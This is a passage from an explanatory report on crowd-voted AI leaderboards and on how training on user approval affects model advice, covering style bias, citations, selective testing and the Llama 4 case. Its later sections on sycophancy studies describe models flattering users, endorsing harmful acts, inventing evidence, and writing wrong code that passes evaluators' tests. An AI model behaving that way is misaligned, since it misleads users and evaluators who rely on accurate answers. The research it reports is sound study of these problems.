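For any single vote, these associations are small. Raising the odds by 11% moves a 50% chance of winning to about 53%. Extra length mattered most when both answers were short. In those contests, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers.

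#### Where bold text mattered most

Bold text was associated with 63.7% higher odds of winning in politics, 43.9% in law and 36.0% in health, compared with 22.3% across all subjects by the same method. Mistakes in these three subjects can do serious harm, and many users cannot easily check the answers.

The results do not clearly show that people rely on appearance when they cannot judge the content. The figure was also high for the arts (34.8%) and low for business and finance (16.9%), where advice is hard to check too. Some subjects had few votes, so their exact order is uncertain.

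The association was also weaker in longer conversations. More bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when users voted after one question, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after two or more. The association with varied vocabulary hardly changed. Users who continue a conversation may learn more about each model and so rely less on how its answers look. Alternatively, users who choose to continue may have different questions or read more carefully from the start.

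#### How style control changes the ranking

Small advantages in each vote can move a model a long way up a crowded ranking. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th place and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. After adjusting for length and language as well, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies style control by default, but users can switch it off. On July 27, 2026, doing so dropped GPT-5.3 from 1st place to 47th and raised Mistral Medium from 28th to 2nd.

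#### Bias or part of quality

These results could mean that bold text sways voters whatever the answer says, in which case style control removes a bias. They could also mean that better answers have a clearer structure, in which case style control removes some of the credit those answers deserve.

Suppose two models explain how to contest a parking fine. One lists four steps with each deadline in bold, the other gives the same facts in one dense paragraph, and voters prefer the first. They may prefer it because it looks impressive or because the deadlines are easier to find, but the vote would be the same either way.

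The study's other measurements do not settle the question. Models that used more formatting tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because voters find formatting appealing or because skilled models organise their answers well. Models that used the most formatting fell furthest after the adjustment, but that shows only that the adjustment worked as intended. Comparisons with capability benchmarks did not show which ranking was better.

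Evidence from education suggests that formatting can be useful in itself. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they learned. However, those people were studying material, not choosing between competing answers. And if a model puts a false statement in bold, the reader will find and remember it more easily too.

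An experiment could separate the explanations by showing some voters an answer with formatting and others the same words without it. Any difference in votes would come from the formatting. A further test, such as whether readers understood the answer better, would have to show whether the formatting had helped them or only impressed them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side until someone runs such experiments.

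### Citations

Citations should help voters judge accuracy, because voters can check a claim against its source. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues studied how voters respond to citations, using 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes they collected between March and May 2025 in an arena for models that search the web.

Voters preferred answers with more citations. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise equal one would win about 55% of the time. Citing technical sites, community blogs and social media was associated with slightly more wins, and citing Wikipedia with slightly fewer. Voters may sometimes have had good reasons. In one example about sports news, they preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information to one that cited Wikipedia.

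The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they used AI models to split each answer into claims and compare each claim with its source. They classified each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

Voters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some irrelevant citations led to pages on a related subject that did not contain the claim, which voters could discover only by reading them. Most voters probably took the presence of citations as a sign of care.

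These results are correlations from a fairly small sample of 800 conversations. An answer with many citations may also have been better researched in other ways.

Other results from the same study show that voters notice content. Miroyan and colleagues matched Gemini 2.5 Pro without web access against models that could search. The searching models won 126 of the 216 votes that picked a winner, or 58%, and their advantage was clearest on factual questions. The researchers also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in the ordinary text arena, where they hid its citations. Voters had no clear preference overall, but they favoured the searching version on factual questions. Since they couldn't see the citations, they were probably responding to more precise or up-to-date information.

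### Do voters ignore facts?

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation to AI developers, argues that Arena's voters skim for two seconds, do not check facts and reward answers that are long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

In one case, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who followed the answer would have nearly twice as much batter as the round pan was meant to hold. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

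The examples show that a wrong answer can win, but not how often. Surge does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them or whether the reviewers knew how users had voted. It also gives no evidence for its two-second figure.

Surge's 52% disagreement rate is also hard to interpret. If reviewers had to pick A or B, they would disagree with random votes half the time, so the figure would suggest that Arena's votes are no better than random. If they could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", two careful people could disagree that often. In a small test for Search Arena, three experts agreed with users on 68% of votes, excluding ties. Surge also has a commercial reason to find fault with unpaid voters, since it sells evaluations by paid reviewers. Its examples may still be right, but its overall figure deserves less weight than results from studies that published their methods.

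In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of them. Some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. A person can sincerely want the truth and still vote for a false answer because it looks well sourced.

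*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from people who had submitted data for AI agents to analyse. These voters cited completeness more often than any other reason, including accuracy, for choosing a report. They chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than three AI judges did. The AI judges put more emphasis on validation and consistent numbers. Readers can count charts at a glance, but checking the numbers behind them can take hours.

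#### Errors that voters can see

The evidence better supports the idea that voters punish errors they can see. They strongly reject answers that are badly wrong, and they notice when a model lacks recent information, but they often miss small mistakes and citations that don't support the claim. This is partly an inference, because Fradkin and colleagues measured how serious an error was, not how easy it was to notice. Serious errors are often more obvious, but a tenant may not notice that a confident answer about a lease is entirely wrong.

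An example shows how much the visibility of an error could matter. Suppose one answer is right and the other is wrong but more attractive. Voters who notice the error choose the right answer. The rest judge by appearance, and 60% of them choose the wrong one.

| Share who notice the error | Votes for the right answer |
|---|---|
| 40% | 64% |
| 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 46% |

A large crowd will almost certainly prefer the right answer if 40% notice, but the wrong one if only 10% do, and more votes will make that wrong result more certain. The same voters, following the same rule, can therefore produce a good ranking for easy questions and a misleading one for questions that need expertise.

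Voters' rankings can still agree with factual tests overall. In *DR-Arena*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an automated examiner that wrote research questions from live web pages and checked answers against those pages. It ranked six search models in the same order as Search Arena's voters, except that fifth and sixth place were reversed. The researchers suggest that voters may have overlooked invented numbers in Claude Opus 4.1's well-written answers. Some of the agreement may be luck, because there were only six models and five of them were within 17 points of each other on Search Arena. Deep Research Bench, another test of web research, ranked the same six models in almost the opposite order to the voters.

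Visible errors may also decide fewer votes as models improve. Fradkin and colleagues studied models from 2024 and 2025, and over half of the answers already scored 9 or 10. If today's models make fewer glaring mistakes, voters will more often choose between two answers that both look right, and length and presentation will decide more votes.

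## How developers select and tune models to win votes

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Voters on Arena like long answers, bold text and citations, partly because careful answers often have them. A developer can add these features to raise a model's rank without making its answers more accurate. Poor models can then reach a high rank more easily, so a high rank becomes weaker evidence of quality, and its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule falls towards 1.

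Developers can also raise a model's rank without changing how they train it, by testing many versions and publishing the one voters liked best.

### Best-of-N selection

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true Arena score of 1,500. Arena tests each version privately until its score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes. By chance, some versions score above 1,500 and others below. The developer publishes the highest scorer and drops the rest, which is *best-of-N selection* with N = 10.

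Each version has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,515, because that is 1.5 standard errors above its true score. The chance that all ten score below 1,515 is 0.933¹⁰, or 50%. So half the time, the best of the ten scores more than 15 points too high. The average error is almost the same, at 15.4 points. In general:

expected error = standard error × expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution

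The multiplier is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known critique of Arena, gives the standard error as about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the models are evenly matched. The table combines the multiplier with this standard error.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected error with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each | With 10,000 votes each |
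|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Errors of this size matter when scores are close. Ten extra points would have lifted the tenth-placed model in Arena's late-November ranking to fifth.

Selection can also rank the weaker of two models first. Suppose every version of developer A's model has a true score of 1,490, developer B's model has a true score of 1,500, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. If each developer submits one version, A scores higher 24% of the time. If A submits ten versions and publishes only the one that scores highest, A scores higher than B 68% of the time.

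#### What fresh votes remove

A lucky score does not last, just as a lucky tipster's next ten tips are no better than anyone else's. New votes on the published version will on average reflect its true score. If Arena counts the old votes along with the new ones, a 15-point error from 1,200 votes shrinks to about 8 points after 1,200 new votes and to 1.5 points after 10,800 new votes.

Real versions of a model are rarely equally good, since one may write better code and another may write longer answers. Suppose the true scores of the ten versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest scorer will be about 22 points above the average version. Half of that lead is due to luck and half to a real difference in how much voters like that version, so with fresh votes the lead will shrink to about 11 points.

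That remaining lead is good for users if the winning version gives better answers, because the developer has then used the votes to find its best model. But if all ten versions are equally accurate and differ only in formatting, the developer has picked the formatting that voters like, and further votes will only confirm the choice.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case of a developer tuning a model for Arena. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put it in second place.

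Arena's users had voted on a version of Meta's model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, not the version Meta released. Meta said it had "optimized for conversationality" the version they voted on, AI News reports. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the votes and answers, and added the released version to its ranking.

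The released version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, came 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that the model ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) points out that many models had similar scores, so a fall of 30 places may have been less serious than it sounds. The released model also did fairly well on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many tests. The two ranks are not directly comparable, because the lists cover different models, but neither suggests that the released model was the second best available.

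The original score was misleading because it belonged to a different model from the one people could download. New votes would probably not have corrected it, because voters seem to have preferred the experimental version. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

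### Private testing

Singh and colleagues published their critique a few weeks after the Llama 4 release. To find out which companies were testing unreleased models, they collected 5,864 comparisons from Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models what they were. Many gave answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta". From the answers, they identified 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon on the main arena. They found another 16 from Meta on the arena for images, and none from academic labs.

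These counts are estimates, because models sometimes misstate who made them and Singh and colleagues could not identify 14 of the private models. Meta did not necessarily choose one published score from 27 candidates, since Llama 4 came in more than one version and some of the private models may have been early experiments. The researchers did not have the private models' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta had gained.

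Several of the researchers also have an interest in the result because they work for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They say they began the study after noticing that Arena seldom showed one of Cohere's models to users. They disclose this interest, and some of their co-authors work at universities, but the interest is a reason to check their claims against Arena's reply.

#### Whether the testing was secret and unfair

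Singh and colleagues call private testing an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on March 1, 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena had capacity to test. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI.

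Arena is right that private testing was not a secret, and its figures for Cohere are evidence against the charge that it refused smaller companies. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions. A developer who relied on the earlier policy might not have known that this was allowed. Cohere's researchers say the company learned of the practice only after it contacted Arena in November 2024, and had never tested models privately before then.

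Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison objected that this does not address selection. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases the one that scores best, the published score is still the highest of 20. Willison wanted Arena to show how many versions a developer tested and how the others scored.

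### How much selection raises a score

Singh and colleagues tried selection themselves in March 2025 with Cohere's Aya Vision models. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena, and two different versions of a larger one. The margin of error for each gap in the table assumes the errors in the two scores are independent.

| Models submitted | Scores | Gap | Margin of error for the gap | Models ranked between them |
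|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,069 (±19/23) and 1,052 (±21/22) | 17 | About 30 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,097 (±29/25) and 1,059 (±18/23) | 38 | About 34 | 9 |

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were not meaningfully different. It is right about this, since luck could easily produce a 17-point gap. Arena also complained that the researchers had left out the margins, though their second preprint includes them.

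But selection raises the published score even when the gap is pure luck. With margins this wide, a developer who publishes the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about six points on average. Voters probably did prefer one version of the larger model to the other, because the gap slightly exceeds its margin of error. Singh and colleagues describe those scores as the "extreme ends" of what they observed, so the usual gap may be smaller.

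#### The disputed simulation

The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more versions. Their second preprint puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures cannot both be right, because testing more versions should raise the expected gain. An appendix repeats the lower figure, so the higher one may be left over from an earlier draft. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, gives neither figure, and neither do the slides that Singh and colleagues prepared for it.

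Both figures depend on how much the versions differ. A 50-point gain from 20 versions implies that their measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a 100-point gain from ten versions implies one of 65. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the researchers chose this spread and it determined the result. The objection is fair, so neither figure is good evidence of the gains on Arena.

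Arena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data, found a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives about 18 points for the same case, but their formula is an approximation that runs somewhat high, and an exact calculation gives about 14. The two sides nearly agree about the effect of luck, and Arena is right that this effect fades with new votes.

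Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree mainly about real differences between versions. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues estimate that testing 50 of them produces a gain of about 56 points. The exact figure is about 47, of which only about 4 points are luck. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as bias, while Arena treats the 43 points that come from real differences as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The Decoder reports that Arena also said it was positive if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

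Arena's argument is sound for someone who wants the model voters like most, but weaker for someone who wants accurate legal advice, because some of what voters like has little to do with accuracy. A developer that can test 50 versions also has an advantage over one that submits a single model, even if both are equally good at building models.

### Who gets the data

Arena's users also produce data that developers can train on. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. A group of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences may restrict their use, received 29.7% in total. Another 41 fully open-source models, which have looser licences, received 8.9%.

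Arena objected that open models had received 40.9%, and that the researchers had left out models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena is right that the figure for open-source models alone understates how much data went to models people can download, but two companies still received about as much as all the open models put together, as the researchers said.

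Some of this inequality came from Arena's choice to show new and highly ranked models more often, which it says improves the experience for users. On their peak days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the comparisons that the researchers collected, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, got above 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual difference because they come from samples of about 100 to 150 comparisons a day, and OpenAI's came the day after it released GPT-4.5.

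Testing private versions also gives developers more user prompts. When Cohere went from one version on Arena to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers that connect their own models to Arena can record every prompt sent to them. Developers whose models run on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving their models.

Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones, because users often repeat questions, sometimes word for word, from one month to the next. Users also ask about some subjects more than others. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

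### Training on arena data

To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. The AI model GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

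| Training data from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain that the researchers report as 112%. Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain 112% on Arena itself.

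The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena's data would also win a model more live votes, but it did not measure that gain. Arena's own researchers published ArenaHard, and its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, so a model that does much better on ArenaHard should normally do better with voters. But Goodhart's law applies to ArenaHard too. Training on Arena's data may have taught the model to write answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people would, in which case the old correlation would overstate the gain.

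The MMLU scores show that a model can do much better on Arena's kind of question without gaining factual knowledge. Its answers may still have improved in ways a multiple-choice test would miss, such as clearer explanations or better code. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top of Arena's ranking. That is one person's impression, but it fits the result.

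The experiment also cannot show what large developers do with their data. Singh and colleagues think these developers probably use it to gain an advantage. A developer could benefit without training on the votes directly, for example by using them to decide how much code or mathematics to include in training. A model tuned to please voters may also become more sycophantic.

### What Arena has changed

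Arena accepted some of the criticism. In a policy dated May 27, 2025, LMArena (2025) stated that all developers could test several versions before release. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, Arena would mark the published score as "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised that from July 2025 it would release all the votes used in its public ranking, but not the prompts and answers.

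The same policy promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. The drop in appearances affected 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, compared with 80% of proprietary models. In simulations, removing a model while users' questions were changing could put the remaining models in the wrong order. The simulations used invented models, so they show that the problem can arise but not how large it was on Arena.

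By April 30, 2026, Arena had widened its warning about early scores. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena labels a score "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, even if it tested only one version. Arena keeps the label until it has collected "enough" fresh votes, but the policy no longer specifies how many. Arena also promises to share only "a fraction" of its data, a weaker commitment than it made in 2025.

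The 2026 policy also addresses the problem with Maverick. A developer can have a model ranked shortly before its full release if people can already use it on Arena. But the developer must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena will remove the model from the ranking if the two differ.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a developer could test, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple versions "subject to our system's constraints". Under the policy, Arena sends the results of anonymous tests privately to the developer, who can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Someone who sees a model leading the ranking by seven points therefore cannot tell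 whether its developer tested one version or 50.

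## How training on user approval changes advice

Developers can train a model on Arena votes, on comparisons of answers that they pay people to make, and on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in the developers' own apps. Training on these judgements makes the model more likely to write answers that people approve of. If people approve of a wrong answer because it is pleasant or convincing, training can make the model write more answers like it.

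### From ratings to rewards

A chatbot starts as a *base model*, which has learned to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Human approval usually enters after that, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
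2. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, or reward.
3. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point.

During training, the reward model rates the chatbot's answers in place of people, who could not read them all. It often uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena's ranking, but it scores single answers instead of whole models and uses a natural logarithmic scale.

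Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the effect of the last step. With ideal training, the chance of each answer changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of training, and a higher β moves the chatbot further towards answers with high rewards. Neither formula includes a term for accuracy, so the reward model learns to favour accurate answers only to the extent that people chose them.

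### How a missed error becomes a habit

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that they can stop paying rent until the landlord fixes a leak, but local law doesn't allow this. Before RLHF, the chatbot agrees with the tenant 20% of the time and corrects them 80%. Raters who notice the error choose the correction. Among raters who don't notice it, 60% choose the agreeable answer because it is nicer to read.

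The table shows how often the chatbot agrees with the tenant after training, assuming the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the tenant or corrects them.

| Strength of training (β) | If 40% of raters notice the error | If 10% notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no RLHF) | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 1% | 36% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 55% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 86% |

If 10% of raters notice, the wrong answer wins only 54% of comparisons, but strong training turns that small preference into a habit.

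Real answers vary, and a few that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many that win narrowly. Suppose answers that agree with the tenant win 60% of the votes in nine out of ten match-ups with corrections, and 1% in the tenth. They win 54% of all votes, but their average reward is lower than that of the corrections, so mild training would make agreement less common. Training also has little agreement to amplify if the chatbot already corrects the tenant almost every time.

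Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's error above a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, the same procedure made agreement less common.

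Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone with a false belief may prefer the answer that shares it. They have not tested this idea. In both arena votes and thumbs-up ratings, people rate answers to their own prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the answers instead became "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

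OpenAI published a longer account on May 2. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company thought this signal, combined with other changes involving memory and more recent data, had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the ratings are a likely cause of the sycophancy but perhaps not the only one.

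A thumbs-up records only how the user feels at the time. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may give one straight away, and the rating stays in the data even if the business fails a year later.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but did not identify the problem as sycophancy, which the release process did not test for. OpenAI favoured the users' positive response over the experts' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

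The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers that users liked.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

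### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama.

- **Personal advice:** People who answered a set of advice questions endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher.
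- **Disputes:** The models endorsed the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where the community had judged that user to be in the wrong.
- **Harmful acts:** The models endorsed 47% of acts that involved things like deception, illegality or self-harm.

The figures for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear position. The study's headline finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The 49% appears to mean percentage points, because it is about the average of the three figures above, and a relative increase from the Reddit community's rate of zero is undefined.

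The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

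| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Participants' own disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also preferred the replies that had this effect. They rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described the model as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply affected their view of the dispute just as much.

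These results are limited because nobody knows who was at fault in participants' own disputes, so some participants may have been right to feel better about their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues also compared sycophantic advice only with critical advice, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

#### A comparison with no AI

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included choosing how to invest money, choosing how much to give a stranger and predicting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without advice, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

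The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet it drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. It also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of arguments were supportive, and the two groups hardly moved closer but did not move further apart. Of the 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82% expected sycophantic advice to push people apart.

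One-sided advice can evidently contain useful facts and some counterarguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, which would also explain why an unusually sycophantic chatbot had a different effect.

The two studies are compatible because one dealt mainly with blame in personal disputes and the other mostly with economic decisions, and they compared sycophantic advice with different things. Someone deciding how to invest can use a fact from a biased answer, but someone who asks "was I wrong?" may take away little except the verdict.

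#### Whether users want more flattery

Truthfulness was the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's international survey, and Arena's voters reject answers that are badly wrong. Approval therefore carries some information about accuracy, but users may not enjoy an advisor that disagrees with them.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions. They first tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly argued for wrong ones. The version instructed to put accuracy first ended with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

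Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They rated the versions told to flatter no higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and enjoyable.

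These results suggest that current models already flatter about as much as users like. A developer who follows approval ratings would have little reason to make a model more sycophantic, but making it more candid would lower its ratings. However, Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have been rated lower because of its tone, and a warmer version that was equally firm about the facts might have done better.

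### Convincing raters without being right

A model can win approval for a wrong answer by flattering the user or by arguing persuasively. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. For one version of the story task, they built the reward model from Arena votes. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes for each program.

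After the model was trained on the reward from Arena votes, evaluators approved of 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
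| Stories, people's ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical, and its argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained models argued more consistently, and one quoted made-up statistics that an evaluator found persuasive. On programming tasks, the trained model's incorrect code often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

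Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software had cut the stories so short that the remaining text was not enough to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded, and the model could not learn to answer correctly.

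When the training that used Arena votes was repeated with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The other two set-ups were not retested, and the part with human evaluators was not repeated. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about a third of the problems cut short.

This critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, but much of the increase was probably due to the missing text. The study is still evidence about a special case, in which neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts. That case may matter for advice, because a rater who compares two answers about a lease without reading the lease, or without knowing the law, can also judge little beyond how each answer sounds. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an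 incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect usually is.

### How much of the problem comes from approval

RLHF may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They gave every copy three sycophancy tests, which made nine comparisons. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or reduced it in the other five. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

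Supervised fine-tuning also involved 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. The researchers used each model's internal activity to score its training datasets for sycophancy. In all three models, the four datasets with the highest average scores were used for supervised fine-tuning. The highest-scoring datasets tended to describe named people and use words such as "pleased" and "glad".

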